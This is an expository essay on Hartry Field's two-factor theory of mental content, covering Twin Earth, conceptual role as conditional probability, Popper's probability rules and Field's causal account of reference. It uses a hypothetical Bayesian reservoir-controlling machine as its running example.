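# Field's Two-Factor Theory of Content and the Goals of Bayesian Agents

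## Goals, beliefs and the two sides of their content

The American philosopher Hartry Field proposed his two-factor theory of content in 1977 to explain, within the philosophy of mind, what gives thoughts their meaning. The theory divides a thought's meaning into two parts. The first is internal. It is the thought's role in a person's reasoning, which Field describes using that person's degrees of belief. The second is the thought's connection to the world, which includes the things it refers to and the conditions under which it is true. Field gave a separate theory of this second part.

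Beliefs are the standard examples of mental states with content, but goals have content too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines the content of a mental state as the way the state represents the world as being. A farmer can believe that the reservoir is full or want it to be full, and only the attitude differs, not the content. Distinguishing the attitudes matters because, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may have one as its goal.

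### A Bayesian agent and its reservoir

Field's theory works with degrees of belief, so the natural agent to apply it to is a Bayesian one. A Bayesian agent has a world model, which is an internal representation of its surroundings and how they change. It assigns a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, to each thing the model can represent. It also has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it.

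People use "world model" loosely, as Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The term now covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models of how a system changes. The relevant feature here is that the agent can use its model to predict what its actions would bring about.

For example, a machine might keep a reservoir full of what it represents as "water". It controls one inlet valve and has a barometer and gauges for depth, density and conductivity. None of these instruments detects water as such, so water is a latent variable in the machine's model, meaning that the machine infers it from the readings. The machine's goal sentence, the internal representation that it acts to make true, is "The reservoir is full of water".

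Whether such a machine has a mind doesn't matter much. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats an artificial agent's goal as a utility function over the possible states in the agent's model of its environment. A designer could instead define it over sensor readings, such as those from a reservoir's gauges, but de Blanc objects that a reading is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that the designer cares about.

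Suppose the reservoir is a little low tonight. The machine can open the valve or keep it shut, and its credence in rain is 0.25. The numbers in the cells are utilities.

| | No rain (0.75) | Rain (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | full, no spill: 10 | full, but overflowing: 4 |
| Keep it shut | low: 0 | full, no spill: 10 |

The machine picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

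$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Opening the valve gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. Keeping it shut gets 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. So the machine opens the valve. (Decision theorists disagree about what it means to suppose that the agent performs an act, but their answers agree when the act has no bearing on the state, and a valve has no bearing on the weather.)

Now suppose the barometer falls. Before it fell, the machine gave a credence of 0.225 to falling pressure with rain and 0.075 to falling pressure without rain. Its conditional credence P(rain | falling pressure), which is the credence it gave to rain on the supposition that the pressure falls, was therefore 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75. Once the machine learns that the pressure has fallen, 0.75 becomes its credence in rain. Opening the valve is now worth 5.5 and keeping it shut is worth 7.5, so the machine keeps it shut, with the same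 goal it had in the earlier decision.

The choice can also change when the credences stay the same and only the utilities differ. If the utility of an overflow is 9 instead of 4, opening the valve is worth 9.25, so the machine opens it whether or not the barometer is falling. The outcomes are still ranked in the same order (full is best, overflowing next, low worst), so the ranking alone would not be enough to predict the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker deciding about an umbrella, whose best choice differs between two utility functions that rank the outcomes identically.

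### Twin Earth

These sums don't depend on what the liquid really is. In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a story about an imaginary planet to show why that matters.

In Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is almost identical to Earth, but where Earth has H2O in its rain and lakes, Twin Earth has a different compound, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and nobody can tell the two apart in ordinary conditions. The year is 1750, so no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid consists of. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same interior monologue, and they accept the same sentences containing "water". Putnam claims that "water" nevertheless refers to H2O when Oscar uses it and to XYZ when his twin does.

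Putnam denies that the word covered both liquids in 1750, because he thinks speakers used it for a natural kind. They meant whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the local lakes, and they left it to later inquiry to find out what makes something the same liquid. An Earth speaker in 1750 who called some XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that chemists could expose fifty years later. The argument depends on what Earth's lakes actually contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if some of the stuff in them had turned out to be H2O and the rest XYZ, the English word would have referred to both, and there would have been no difference in reference between the planets.

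Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers soon extended the argument to thoughts. Twin Oscar has never seen or drunk any H2O, and nobody has ever told him about it, so it is hard to see how he could have beliefs about it or want a glass of it.

"The content of Oscar's thought" could mean either of two things. Narrow content, or the internal factor, is the content that any exact duplicate of Oscar must share, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. Wide content also depends on the thinker's surroundings. The reference factor is the part of content that links a representation to things and properties in the world, and Oscar and his twin differ in this factor.

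As is well known, Twin Oscar can't be an exact duplicate of Oscar, because human bodies are mostly water. A machine of dry metal and silicon avoids this problem. Imagine the reservoir machine beside a lake on Earth and an exact copy beside the matching lake on Twin Earth, with the same history of readings. Both machines have the same credences, utilities and goal sentence. Both calculate an expected utility of 8.5 for opening the valve and 2.5 for not opening it, so both open it. But if Putnam's verdict carries over, their goals have different targets, meaning the states of the world that would satisfy them. The Earth machine's goal requires H2O in the reservoir, and its twin's requires XYZ. If someone then fills the Earth machine's reservoir with imported XYZ, the gauge readings don't change and the machine's credence in its goal sentence stays near 1, but its goal is not satisfied.

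That condition may not hold. Putnam's verdict depends on English speakers using "water" to name the kind their samples belong to. The machine's latent variable might instead stand for any liquid with the right density and conductivity, in which case the two copies have the same target and XYZ would meet it. The calculations above don't settle this question about reference.

### Why both sides matter

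Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, argues against responding to Twin Earth by dropping narrow content and keeping only wide content. In the paper's example, Block is standing in front of a swimming pool when Block's pants catch fire. Block thinks that the pool is full of water and that water puts out fires, and so jumps in. Block's duplicate on Twin Earth reasons the same way beside a pool of XYZ and also jumps.

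Block accepts that the two thoughts differ in content, since they are about different liquids. But they also share something, which is part of a common explanation of why both people jump. If all content were wide, we would explain the first jump by a belief about H2O and the second by a belief about XYZ, and leave out what the two thoughts share.

The wide side of content matters too. On Twin Earth, whether the belief that "water" puts out fires is true depends on what XYZ does to a flame. Suppose XYZ were flammable and nobody had found out yet. Block's twin would have reasoned exactly as Block did and jumped in for the same inner reason, but the XYZ would have made the fire worse.

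Block's other example concerns preferences, which are closer to goals. He imagines a tour bus where half the travelers are from Earth and half are from Twin Earth, with no relevant differences in their genes or history of sensory stimulation. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking gasoline. If preferences are classified by wide content, the Twin Earthlings have no such preference, because they have no thoughts about water at all. A psychologist would then have to attribute much of the variation in preferences on the bus to a factor that makes no difference to anyone's proteins or synapses. Block compares this to action at a distance and concludes that psychology needs a way of classifying attitudes that groups the twins together.

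This is a good argument that some such way of sorting is useful, but one could still dispute whether psychology needs it. In reply to a related argument from causation, Tyler Burge, the best-known critic of narrow content, argues that sciences often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ whose function is to pump waste would count as different organs even if a surgeon could swap one for the other. Gabriel Segal, who defends narrow content, denies that Twin Earth shows that any content is wide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates his point, people once reasoned and acted on their ideas about phlogiston and witches, even though there was nothing in the environment for those ideas to be about. Goals can be like this too. A witch-hunter's goal guides a great deal of behavior, though no witch will ever satisfy it.

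In the converse of Twin Earth, the reference stays the same and the internal factor changes. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, uses the example of "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies", which are about the same man but which a person can treat very differently. The reservoir machine could be in this position if it had a second latent variable, "H2O", tied to a laboratory analyzer, and a low credence that H2O and water go together. A message that a tanker of H2O has arrived at the gate would then do little to make it open the gate, even if "water" refers to H2O all along.

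### Conceptual role and two-factor theories

If duplicates share narrow content, the usual candidate for that content is conceptual role, which is what a representation does in an agent's reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* introduces the idea with the word "brother". On this view, grasping the word means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother".

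For Block, a representation's conceptual role covers inference between sentences and also how the representation combines with others to lead from sensory input to bodily action. The role excludes causes and effects that have nothing to do with reasoning or decision. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which doesn't include the fact that herring may occasionally amuse a penguin. Similarly, activity in the machine's "water" variable may warm a chip slightly, but this is not part of the variable's conceptual role. The role does include the fact that certain density readings raise the machine's credence in water, and that the variable affects the valve by figuring in the goal sentence.

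Conceptual role in this sense ends at the machine's own sensors and valve controls, so the copies on Earth and Twin Earth have the same role. If Putnam is right about the twins, role alone therefore cannot determine reference. A two-factor theory uses conceptual role to explain the internal factor, and it explains reference and truth in some other way, perhaps with a theory of causal links to the environment. Field, Brian Loar, Colin McGinn and Block proposed versions in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Block described the approach as "more of a framework for a theory than a theory" and named Field's as the one precise version, because Field defines sameness of role through conditional probabilities.

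The most common objection is that narrow content isn't really content, because a conceptual role by itself can't be true or false of the world the way a thought can. Jerry Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if you remove a meaning's relation to the world, what remains is still a meaning. Block thinks this is mostly a dispute about words. When one person hits another, the hitting is a relation between two people, but it requires the movement of the fist, which belongs to only one of them. Narrow content is like that movement, and Block is willing to call it a determinant of meaning instead of a kind of meaning.

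That reply seems fair for beliefs, but it leaves more to worry about for goals. The point of a goal is to bring about one state of the world and not another, and an internal role that is compatible with both H2O and XYZ does not determine which. Do the reservoir machine's credences supply even the internal side of its goal, or does that side need something else as well? And what do all of those credences together leave open about what has to be in the reservoir?

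## Field's account of internal role as conditional probability

The reservoir machine's credence in rain rose from 0.25 to 0.75 when the barometer fell. For Field, facts like this make up the internal side of meaning. In "Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role" (1977), he describes a thought's role by how credible the thinker finds it under different suppositions.

Field assumes, as does the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that people think in an inner language whose sentences have parts, just as spoken sentences do. Harman explained meaning by the causal roles of inner sentences, or which thoughts tend to cause which others. Edwards (1991), in *Extensionalist Semantics after Quine*, notes that other two-factor theorists kept Harman's causal terms, while Field switched to probabilities. For any two inner sentences A and C, Field's credence function P gives the person's credence in A conditional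 on C, written P(A|C).

This makes roles more abstract than they are on a causal account. Suppose the machine's engineers replace a stored table with a long calculation that yields the same number for every pair of sentences. The causal steps inside the machine change, but the sentences' roles, in Field's sense, stay the same. Field's function also relates only sentences to one another, whereas Block's conceptual role extended from sensory input to bodily action. Field's P relates "The density gauge reads normal" to "The reservoir is full of water", but it includes neither the gauge nor the valve.

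### The rules for credences

Textbooks usually start from unconditional credences and define the conditional ones as ratios:

$$P(A\mid C)=\frac{P(A\wedge C)}{P(C)}$$

The calculation about the barometer worked this way. Field instead follows Karl Popper, who took conditional probability as the basic notion and laid down rules for it directly. Leblanc and Morgan (1984), in *Probability Functions and Their Assumption Sets*, use a version of Popper's rules for a small language whose only logical words are "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). For any sentences A, B and C:

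- $P(A\mid B)\ge 0$.
- $P(A\mid A)=1$.
- $P(\neg A\mid B)=1-P(A\mid B)$, unless every sentence whatever has credence 1 on the supposition B.
- $P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid B\wedge C)\times P(B\mid C)$.
- The order of the two halves of a conjunction makes no difference, on either side of the bar.
- At least one credence is different from 1.

The product rule, fourth on the list, gives back the old ratios wherever they exist.

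The rule for negation includes "unless" to handle contradictions. Let K be "It is raining and it is not raining". Since P(K|K) = 1, the product rule requires both "It is raining" and "It is not raining" to have credence 1 on the supposition K, because two numbers no greater than 1 can only multiply to 1 if each of them is 1. That would break the negation rule, so Popper makes an exception for suppositions like K, on which every sentence has credence 1. Leblanc and Morgan call such suppositions abnormal.

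Popper's rules are deliberately stated without mentioning truth or logic, so we can use credences to explain what a logical truth is without circularity. Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, sets out the more familiar rules for credences in sentences. Starting from those rules would make the explanation circular, because one of them is that every logical truth has probability 1.

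### Snow, grass and a trick of the eye

Field's criterion for sameness of role is short. Two sentences A and B have the same role for a person exactly when

$$P(A\mid C)=P(B\mid C)\quad\text{for every sentence } C$$

in that person's inner language.

The standard test case is the pair "Snow is white" and "Grass is green". Both are true, so a theory based only on truth values has trouble explaining why they differ in meaning. A person's present confidence doesn't distinguish them either if, for example, they have a credence of 0.99 in each.

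If the person now supposes that cold things look white only because of an optical illusion, "Snow is white" falls to 0.6, while "Grass is green" stays at 0.99 because grass is not especially cold. (In Edwards's version, everything develops a bluish tinge below 0°C and the eye compensates.) A single supposition that gives the sentences different probabilities is enough to give them different roles.

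| | No supposition | Cold things look white only through a trick of the eye |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| "Grass is green" | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The person doesn't need to take the trick of the eye at all seriously. If their credence in it is one in a thousand, cases with the trick contribute 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 to their credence that snow is white, and cases without it contribute the remaining 0.9894. The overall credence would be almost the same if nobody had thought of the trick. The difference between the sentences appears in the person's conditional credences but not in a list of their present opinions.

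Edwards describes most speakers as certain that snow is white and that grass is green, with a credence of 1 in both sentences. This would defeat Field's account if conditional probability had its textbook definition, P(A | C) = P(A ∧ C)/P(C). If P(A) = 1, then P(A ∧ C) = P(C), so the ratio is 1 for every C with nonzero credence. "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" would therefore have the same role, as would every other sentence the speaker was certain of.

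Being certain that something is false leads to the same trouble. If someone is certain that there are no witches and no phlogiston, "There is a witch in the barn" and "There is phlogiston in the barn" would both have credence 0 on every supposition for which the ratio is defined, so the two sentences would come out as synonyms.

So Edwards's speaker can lower their credence in white snow on the supposition of the bluish tinge only if they give the tinge a credence of exactly 0 and P(A|C) still has a value. This is why Field needs conditional credence to be primitive. People can reason about things they are sure are false, and how they do so is part of what their words mean to them.

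Popper's rules permit such reasoning but don't guarantee it. Leblanc and Morgan define the assumption set of a credence function as the sentences that have credence 1 on every supposition, including the supposition that they are false. This is stronger than certainty. Edwards's speaker is certain that snow is white but doesn't assume it in this sense, since the bluish tinge would lower their credence. Leblanc and Morgan prove that any consistent set of sentences can be an assumption set if it includes everything that follows from it.

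An agent at one extreme has an assumption set that settles every question. Leblanc and Morgan show that only one credence function fits each such set, and that all its values are 0 or 1. Any supposition this agent rejects is abnormal, so supposing it sends the credence of every sentence to 1. The agent's sentences therefore have only two roles, one for those it accepts and one for those it rejects, and "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" again have the same role. An agent at the other extreme assumes only the truths of logic and can suppose anything consistent without its credences all going to 1. Leblanc and Morgan name this kind of credence function after Rudolf Carnap. Field's criterion separates meanings well only for agents reasonably close to this second extreme.

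### What sharing a role amounts to

Some pairs of sentences have the same role for everyone whose credences follow the rules. The simplest is a sentence and its double negation, such as "The reservoir is full" and "It is not the case that the reservoir is not full". On any normal supposition C, applying the negation rule twice gives

$$P(\neg\neg A\mid C)=1-P(\neg A\mid C)=1-(1-P(A\mid C))=P(A\mid C)$$

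and on an abnormal supposition both sentences have credence 1. So they agree on every supposition, and they share a role.

Less obviously, if A and B share a role, the person must be certain, on every supposition, that A is true if and only if B is. Deriving this consequence shows how demanding the criterion is.

"A if and only if B" can fail in two ways: A without B, or B without A. Take A without B, and let C be any normal supposition. By the product rule,

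$$P(A\wedge\neg B\mid C)=P(A\mid \neg B\wedge C)\times P(\neg B\mid C)$$

Since A and B have the same credence on every supposition, they have the same credence on the supposition ¬B ∧ C. So B can replace A in the first factor, and the product rule then runs backward:

$$P(B\mid \neg B\wedge C)\times P(\neg B\mid C)=P(B\wedge\neg B\mid C)=0$$

The last step holds because a contradiction has credence 0 on any normal supposition. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that B without A also has credence 0, so "A if and only if B" has credence 1. On an abnormal supposition it has credence 1 automatically.

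The converse also holds. If A without B and B without A both have credence 0 on every normal supposition, then on each one A and B have the same credence as A ∧ B, and so the same credence as each other. Field's criterion is therefore equivalent to certainty in "A if and only if B" on every normal supposition.

This explains what the criterion has to do with learning. A Bayesian agent who learns E moves its credence in each sentence to what it was on the supposition E. If A and B share a role, they agree after E, and they still agree if the agent goes on to learn something else, because the later credences are the old ones on a longer supposition. No run of evidence could ever lead the agent to believe one of the two sentences more than the other. (Whether the role of a single sentence stays the same while the agent learns is a harder question, and a separate one.)

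The reservoir machine can therefore have a great deal of evidence linking "water" with "H2O" without the two terms having the same role. Suppose it has a credence of 0.95 in each of "The reservoir is full of water" and "The reservoir is full of H2O", and is 99.99 percent sure that they are either both true or both false. If it supposes that the laboratory analyzer finds no hydrogen in the tank, its credence might be 0.9 in the sentence about water and 0.01 in the sentence about H2O. The two sentences then have different roles, so a machine with one as its goal sentence differs internally from a machine with the other.

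If the criterion errs, it errs in the opposite direction, by giving the same role to sentences that express different thoughts. All logical truths have credence 1 on every supposition, so they all have the same role, however complicated they are. Any two logically equivalent sentences also have the same role, even if the proof of their equivalence is very long. But a student can easily believe an axiom and doubt a theorem that follows from it, and it's natural to say that these are two different thoughts.

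How serious this problem is depends on whether P represents a person's actual credences or those of an ideally rational agent. Edwards takes the function to capture the probabilities that a person implicitly assigns to sentences. On that reading, the account is false of the student, whose actual credences break Popper's rules. Dietz instead describes conceptual roles in Field's theory as constraints on what counts as a *reasonable* distribution of credence, and Leblanc and Morgan also say explicitly that their functions are for rational agents, who believe whatever their assumptions imply. On this second reading, the student has made an understandable mistake about what to believe, and the theorem still has the role it would have for someone who reasoned perfectly. This reading is more defensible, but the internal factor was supposed to explain how people actually reason and behave, and an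 idealized role explains the student's behavior only to the extent that the student reasons as an ideal agent would.

### From sentences to words

A person has credences in sentences, such as "Snow is white", but not in single words, such as "snow", so the criterion extends to words by substitution. Two words have the same role for a person if replacing one with the other never changes a sentence's role for that person.

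In Block's examples, the thoughts "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" are about the same man when Block thinks them. But if Block believed he was Napoleon, the thought about Ned Block would not make him jump out of the way. Even if he is certain of his own name, he can suppose that he is Napoleon and that a truck is heading for him. Given this supposition, his conditional probability for "I am in danger" is close to 1 while his conditional probability for "Ned Block is in danger" stays low, so "I" and "Ned Block" have different roles for him.

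Suppose "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for one Roman orator, share a role for some classicist. "Cicero is Cicero" has credence 1 on every supposition. By the substitution test, replacing the second "Cicero" with "Tully" must preserve the sentence's role, so "Cicero is Tully" must also have credence 1 on every supposition. The names therefore share a role only if the classicist can't coherently suppose that Cicero and Tully were two people. Hardly any pair of ordinary names would pass this test, since most people can imagine finding out that they had mistaken two men for one.

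This argument requires a rule for "is" in the sense of identity, which the small language above doesn't have. According to Seager's *Probabilistic Semantics, Identity and Belief* (1983), the philosopher William Harper's dissertation anticipated Field's approach and included identity.

The words "in any sentence" also need qualifying. The test must leave out sentences that mention the names themselves, such as "'Tully' has five letters", because they would give any two words different roles. Sentences about other people's beliefs are harder to deal with. The classicist might be certain on every supposition that Cicero is Tully, and still wonder whether a neighbor who believes that Cicero gave speeches also believes that Tully did. Including such sentences in the test gives the names different roles after all, but excluding them requires an explanation of why part of the classicist's reasoning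 with the names is irrelevant to their role. Excluding them seems better for a machine like the one at the reservoir, which has no opinions about anyone's beliefs.

### Logic without truth

Logicians normally define an argument as valid if no interpretation of its sentences makes the premises true and the conclusion false. They then show that a proof system is sound, meaning that everything provable from some premises follows from them, and complete, meaning that everything that follows from them is provable. Field showed how to prove soundness and completeness for classical logic using credences in place of truth. Seager describes this kind of semantics as giving "belief conditions" instead of truth conditions.

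In Leblanc and Morgan's version, a set of premises implies A if every credence function that assigns credence 1 to each premise on every supposition also assigns credence 1 to A on every supposition. In the terms used earlier, anyone who assumes the premises also assumes A.

Soundness comes from checking that each step of a proof respects this definition. Take the step from "It is windy and it is raining" to "It is raining". If the conjunction has credence 1 on every supposition C, the product rule gives

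$$P(\text{windy}\mid \text{raining}\wedge C)\times P(\text{raining}\mid C)=1$$

and each factor must be 1. So "It is raining" has credence 1 on every supposition as well.

Completeness is harder to prove. One has to show that if A can't be proved from the premises, some possible credence function accepts the premises on every supposition and doesn't accept A. To build this function, Leblanc and Morgan start a list for each supposition B, containing the premises and B. They go through all the sentences of the language in a fixed order, adding each one if the list stays consistent, or its negation if it doesn't. (If the premises contradict B at the start, they add everything.) On the supposition B, the function then gives credence 1 to whatever the finished list proves and 0 to everything else.

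Leblanc and Morgan check that a function built like this obeys Popper's rules. Every premise has credence 1 on every supposition, because the premises are on every list. Since the premises don't prove A, they are consistent with ¬A, so the finished list for ¬A is consistent and A has credence 0 on the supposition ¬A. The premises therefore have credence 1 on every supposition but A does not, so the premises do not imply A.

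The construction relies only on facts about which sentences are provable from which lists, so it doesn't require any sentence to be true or to refer to anything. For any single normal supposition, the function's 1s and 0s do form exactly the pattern that a logician would write down as an assignment of "true" and "false", and this is part of why the proof works.

A more serious reservation is that the theorems don't show that classical logic is the right one. Seager notes that logicians who devise such systems choose their axioms with the target logic in mind. Different constraints give a different logic. Roeper and Leblanc, in *Absolute probability functions for intuitionistic propositional logic*, find a set of constraints that is sound and complete for intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a general law. The theorems show only that if a person's credences obey Popper's rules,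 the inferences that are safe for that person are the classical ones. This is still useful to Field, because it means that the internal factor can account for the inferential role of "not" and "and" without any help from a theory of reference.

Field later changed the rules. If Alfred is a borderline case of baldness, the question whether he is bald seems to have no answer worth looking for. Field proposed that in such cases one's credences in a sentence and its negation can add up to less than 1, and that the shortfall is one's credence that the matter is indefinite. If one's credence is 1/3 that Alfred is bald and 1/3 that he isn't, the remaining 1/3 is one's credence that it's indefinite whether he is. This gives up the rule for negation, and with it the short derivation about double negation above. Dietz's statement of the new model includes a rule that logically equivalent sentences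 have equal credence, so the model can't also be used to explain logical equivalence. Dietz doubts that such numbers can plausibly be understood as degrees of belief. Whether or not Dietz is right, the change shows that Field's idea of a role doesn't depend on Popper's particular rules.

Field never came to think that truth was the better starting point for logic. In his contribution to Field and Milne's *The Normative Role of Logic*, he tries to connect deductive logic with rational belief, and points out a serious obstacle to treating logic as the science of what necessarily preserves truth. Most people who work on the meaning of logical words start from truth conditions, but Hajek (2014) mentions Field, Leblanc and Harper as exceptions.

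### "Every" and "some"

The small language has no way to say "every" or "some". The usual treatment in this tradition handles "every" through instances. If $t_1, t_2, t_3$ and so on are all the names in the language, then

$$P(\forall x\,F(x)\mid C)=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\big(F(t_1)\wedge\dots\wedge F(t_n)\mid C\big)$$

The credence that everything is F is the limit of the credences in longer and longer conjunctions of instances. "Something is F" is the denial that everything is not-F.

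Suppose the reservoir machine has a credence of 0.999, for each future day, that the reservoir won't overflow, and treats the days as independent. Its credence in no overflow over a thousand days is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 0.37. As the number of days grows without limit, this credence shrinks to 0, so "The reservoir will never overflow" has credence 0. But if the machine has a credence of 0.2 that a safety device makes overflows impossible, its credence in no overflow can't fall below 0.2 for any number of days, and neither can its credence in the general sentence.

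The rule only works if there are enough names. If the machine had a name for one lake and for nothing else, "Every lake contains H2O" would have the same credence, on every supposition, as the instance about that lake, so the two sentences would share a role. That is wrong, because the machine might have strong evidence about its own lake and none about the others. The remedy is to give the language spare names that can stand for things the agent has never singled out. This addition is slightly awkward for a theory of inner role, because the spare names are a logician's device and it isn't obvious that a person's inner language has anything like them.

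The technical side of the project predates Field's paper. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, used probability functions as a semantics for the logic of "not" and "and". Leblanc and Roeper (1999) gave an exhaustive account of the probability functions that suit a logic with quantifiers.

One extension, the Temple University dissertation *Absolute Comparative Probabilistic Semantics* (1987), replaces numerical probabilities with the relation "is not more probable than" between sentences. It proves soundness and completeness both with and without quantifiers. Avoiding numbers is attractive to anyone who doubts that people have a credence of 0.6 in something rather than 0.61. But the relation ranks sentences without any suppositions, so two sentences of which a person is equally certain have the same rank, just as they had the same unconditional credence. To distinguish "Snow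 is white" from "Grass is green" for Edwards's speaker, Field would need to rank sentences on suppositions too.

### One person at a time

Field limited his criterion to synonymy for one person. It doesn't determine when one person's sentence means the same as another's.

The reason is that the equation must hold for every C. Within one person, the same C appears on both sides. But suppose Ana and Ben each have an inner sentence that they would express by "Snow is white", and we want to know whether the two sentences have the same role. We would have to compare Ana's credence in her sentence, on the supposition that cold things look white through a trick of the eye, with Ben's credence in his on the same supposition. To do that, we need to know which of Ben's inner sentences is the same supposition as Ana's. If we pick the one with the same meaning, we have assumed the kind of fact we were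 trying to explain. Even with the right matching, Ana's credence might be 0.6 and Ben's 0.7, and the equation would fail although they seem to understand each other perfectly.

Logical words are easier to match between people. If Ana and Ben are both reasonable, their credence functions both follow the product rule, so each has some inner device that works like "and". There is no comparable rule for "snow".

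Roles are even easier to compare between exact duplicates. Because Oscar's brain corresponds to his twin's, their inner sentences can be matched one to one without knowing what the sentences mean. Under this matching, all their conditional credences are the same. A role of Field's kind can therefore count as narrow content, even though he offers no general test for sameness of role between people.

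The criterion also covers only what goes on inside the agent. The function P has infinitely many values, and all of them are the same for the reservoir machine and its copy on Twin Earth. P relates the machine's "water" to its "rain" and its "density", even under suppositions that the machine will never have reason to entertain. But if Putnam is right about the twins, Field needs something other than P to explain what "water" refers to.

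## Field's separate account of reference and truth

Field had already published most of the other half of the theory, his account of reference and truth, in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972). That paper reworked a method for defining truth that the logician Alfred Tarski had developed in the early 1930s. The result is a truth-theoretic semantics, which derives the truth conditions of whole sentences from what their parts refer to.

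### From words to sentences

Take a small language with names, predicates and the words "not", "and" and "every". Names denote things and predicates apply to things. Simplified slightly, Field's rules are:

- A name with a predicate attached is true exactly when the predicate applies to what the name denotes.
- "Not A" is true exactly when A is not true.
- "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true.
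- "Everything is F" is true exactly when "It is F" comes out true whatever object "it" temporarily names.

Compound names work similarly. "The father of John Quincy Adams" denotes John Adams, because "John Quincy Adams" denotes the son and "father of" holds between the two men.

Under the rule for "every", "it" can name any lake, so it doesn't matter how few names the language has. This avoids the earlier problem with credences, where the language needed spare names for all the lakes the reservoir machine had never singled out.

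The rules determine whether any sentence, however long, is true, given what its simple words denote or apply to. They don't explain how the simple words are linked to the world, a relation Field calls "primitive denotation", but take it as given. Speakers can therefore invent a new name without anyone having to rewrite the rules, and ambiguous words cause no trouble. "John takes grass" might be a remark about one man who smokes marijuana or another who steals turf. The rules apply to each utterance, using whatever "John" and "grass" denote on that occasion.

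### Why a list of references isn't enough

Tarski wanted a definition of truth that contained no unexplained words like "denotes", so he replaced "denotes" with a list. A name N denotes an object a if N is "France" and a is France, or N is "Germany" and a is Germany, and so on for every name in the language.

Field objects that such a list explains nothing, though he doesn't dispute its accuracy. He compares it with a list of valences, the whole numbers that chemists assign to elements to represent how they combine with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have "defined" valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on. Every entry would have been correct, but the list wouldn't have explained why potassium has a valence of +1. Scientists later found the explanation in the structure of atoms.

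The comparison matters to Field because he is a physicalist. He thinks that chemical, biological, psychological and semantic facts all have physical explanations, and he treats this as a well-supported hypothesis. If a woman has one son with hemophilia and one without, biologists look for a physical difference between the eggs rather than settling for the fact that only one carried the gene. Similarly, if the German word "Schnee" refers to snow, some physical connection between snow and German speakers should explain why. Without such a connection, a physicalist would have to give up the word "refers", just as biologists have no use for "has the same soul as". Field jokes that if lists were good enough, we could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch with her victims, if witches cast only finitely many spells.

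Bertrand Russell tried to explain reference by treating a name as short for a description, so that "Cicero" refers to whoever denounced Catiline. But the words in the description need explaining in turn, and Russell had to end the chain with words for things we are directly acquainted with. His account also implies that no discovery could show that Cicero didn't denounce Catiline, which is hard to believe.

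Field put more hope in the causal account that Saul Kripke and others were developing. On this account, "Cicero" refers to Cicero because people who knew the man used the name for him and others picked it up from them, in a chain that leads to us. "Muon" applies to muons because muons affected physicists' instruments, and everyone else got the word from the physicists. Field didn't expect causal relations alone to explain reference, and he was deliberately vague about the details. He also allowed that the explanation might be approximate, since even valence reduces only approximately to physics.

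Field was less demanding about logical words. In a review of Field's collected papers, *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, Koons (2003) notes that several critics found this unprincipled, because if a list connecting names to things explains nothing, it seems no better to state which truth function goes with "and". Field later agreed, and suggested that a logical word stands for the simplest truth function that makes our deductive practice valid. This would let the role of "and" in reasoning determine its contribution to truth, but Koons points out that people make mistakes in reasoning, so the practice has to be idealized first. The same problem came up with the student who believes an axiom and doubts a theorem.

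Field also considers a more general objection, which he suspects W. V. Quine would make. Anyone who accepts that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white already understands "true" well enough, so there may be nothing left for a causal theory to explain. Field replies that biologists understood the word "gene" well long before anyone found out what genes were made of. The later discovery, not their understanding of the word, showed that genes fit into a physical world. This was a reasonable reply in 1972, although Field eventually moved much closer to Quine's position.

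### One sentence from start to finish

In his 1977 paper, Field put the two parts together. Edwards reports his model for the truth conditions of a German sentence:

"Beethoven wohnte in Deutschland" is true if and only if some object x stands in some relation R to some object y, where "Beethoven" refers to x, "Deutschland" refers to y, and "wohnte in" refers to R.

Whether the sentence is true depends on what its words refer to and on facts about Beethoven's life. The causal account, if we had a complete one, would trace "Beethoven" to the composer, "Deutschland" to Germany and "wohnte in" to the relation of having lived in a place. So x is Beethoven, y is Germany and R is having lived in. Beethoven lived in Bonn, Germany, until he was 21, so x bears R to y and the sentence is true.

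A shorter version would be that the sentence is true if and only if Beethoven lived in Germany. Field agrees with Harman that this only translates the German into English, without explaining how either language connects to the world. The longer version also covers cases that the translation doesn't. If German speakers had always used "Deutschland" for France, y would be France, and the sentence would be false because Beethoven never lived there.

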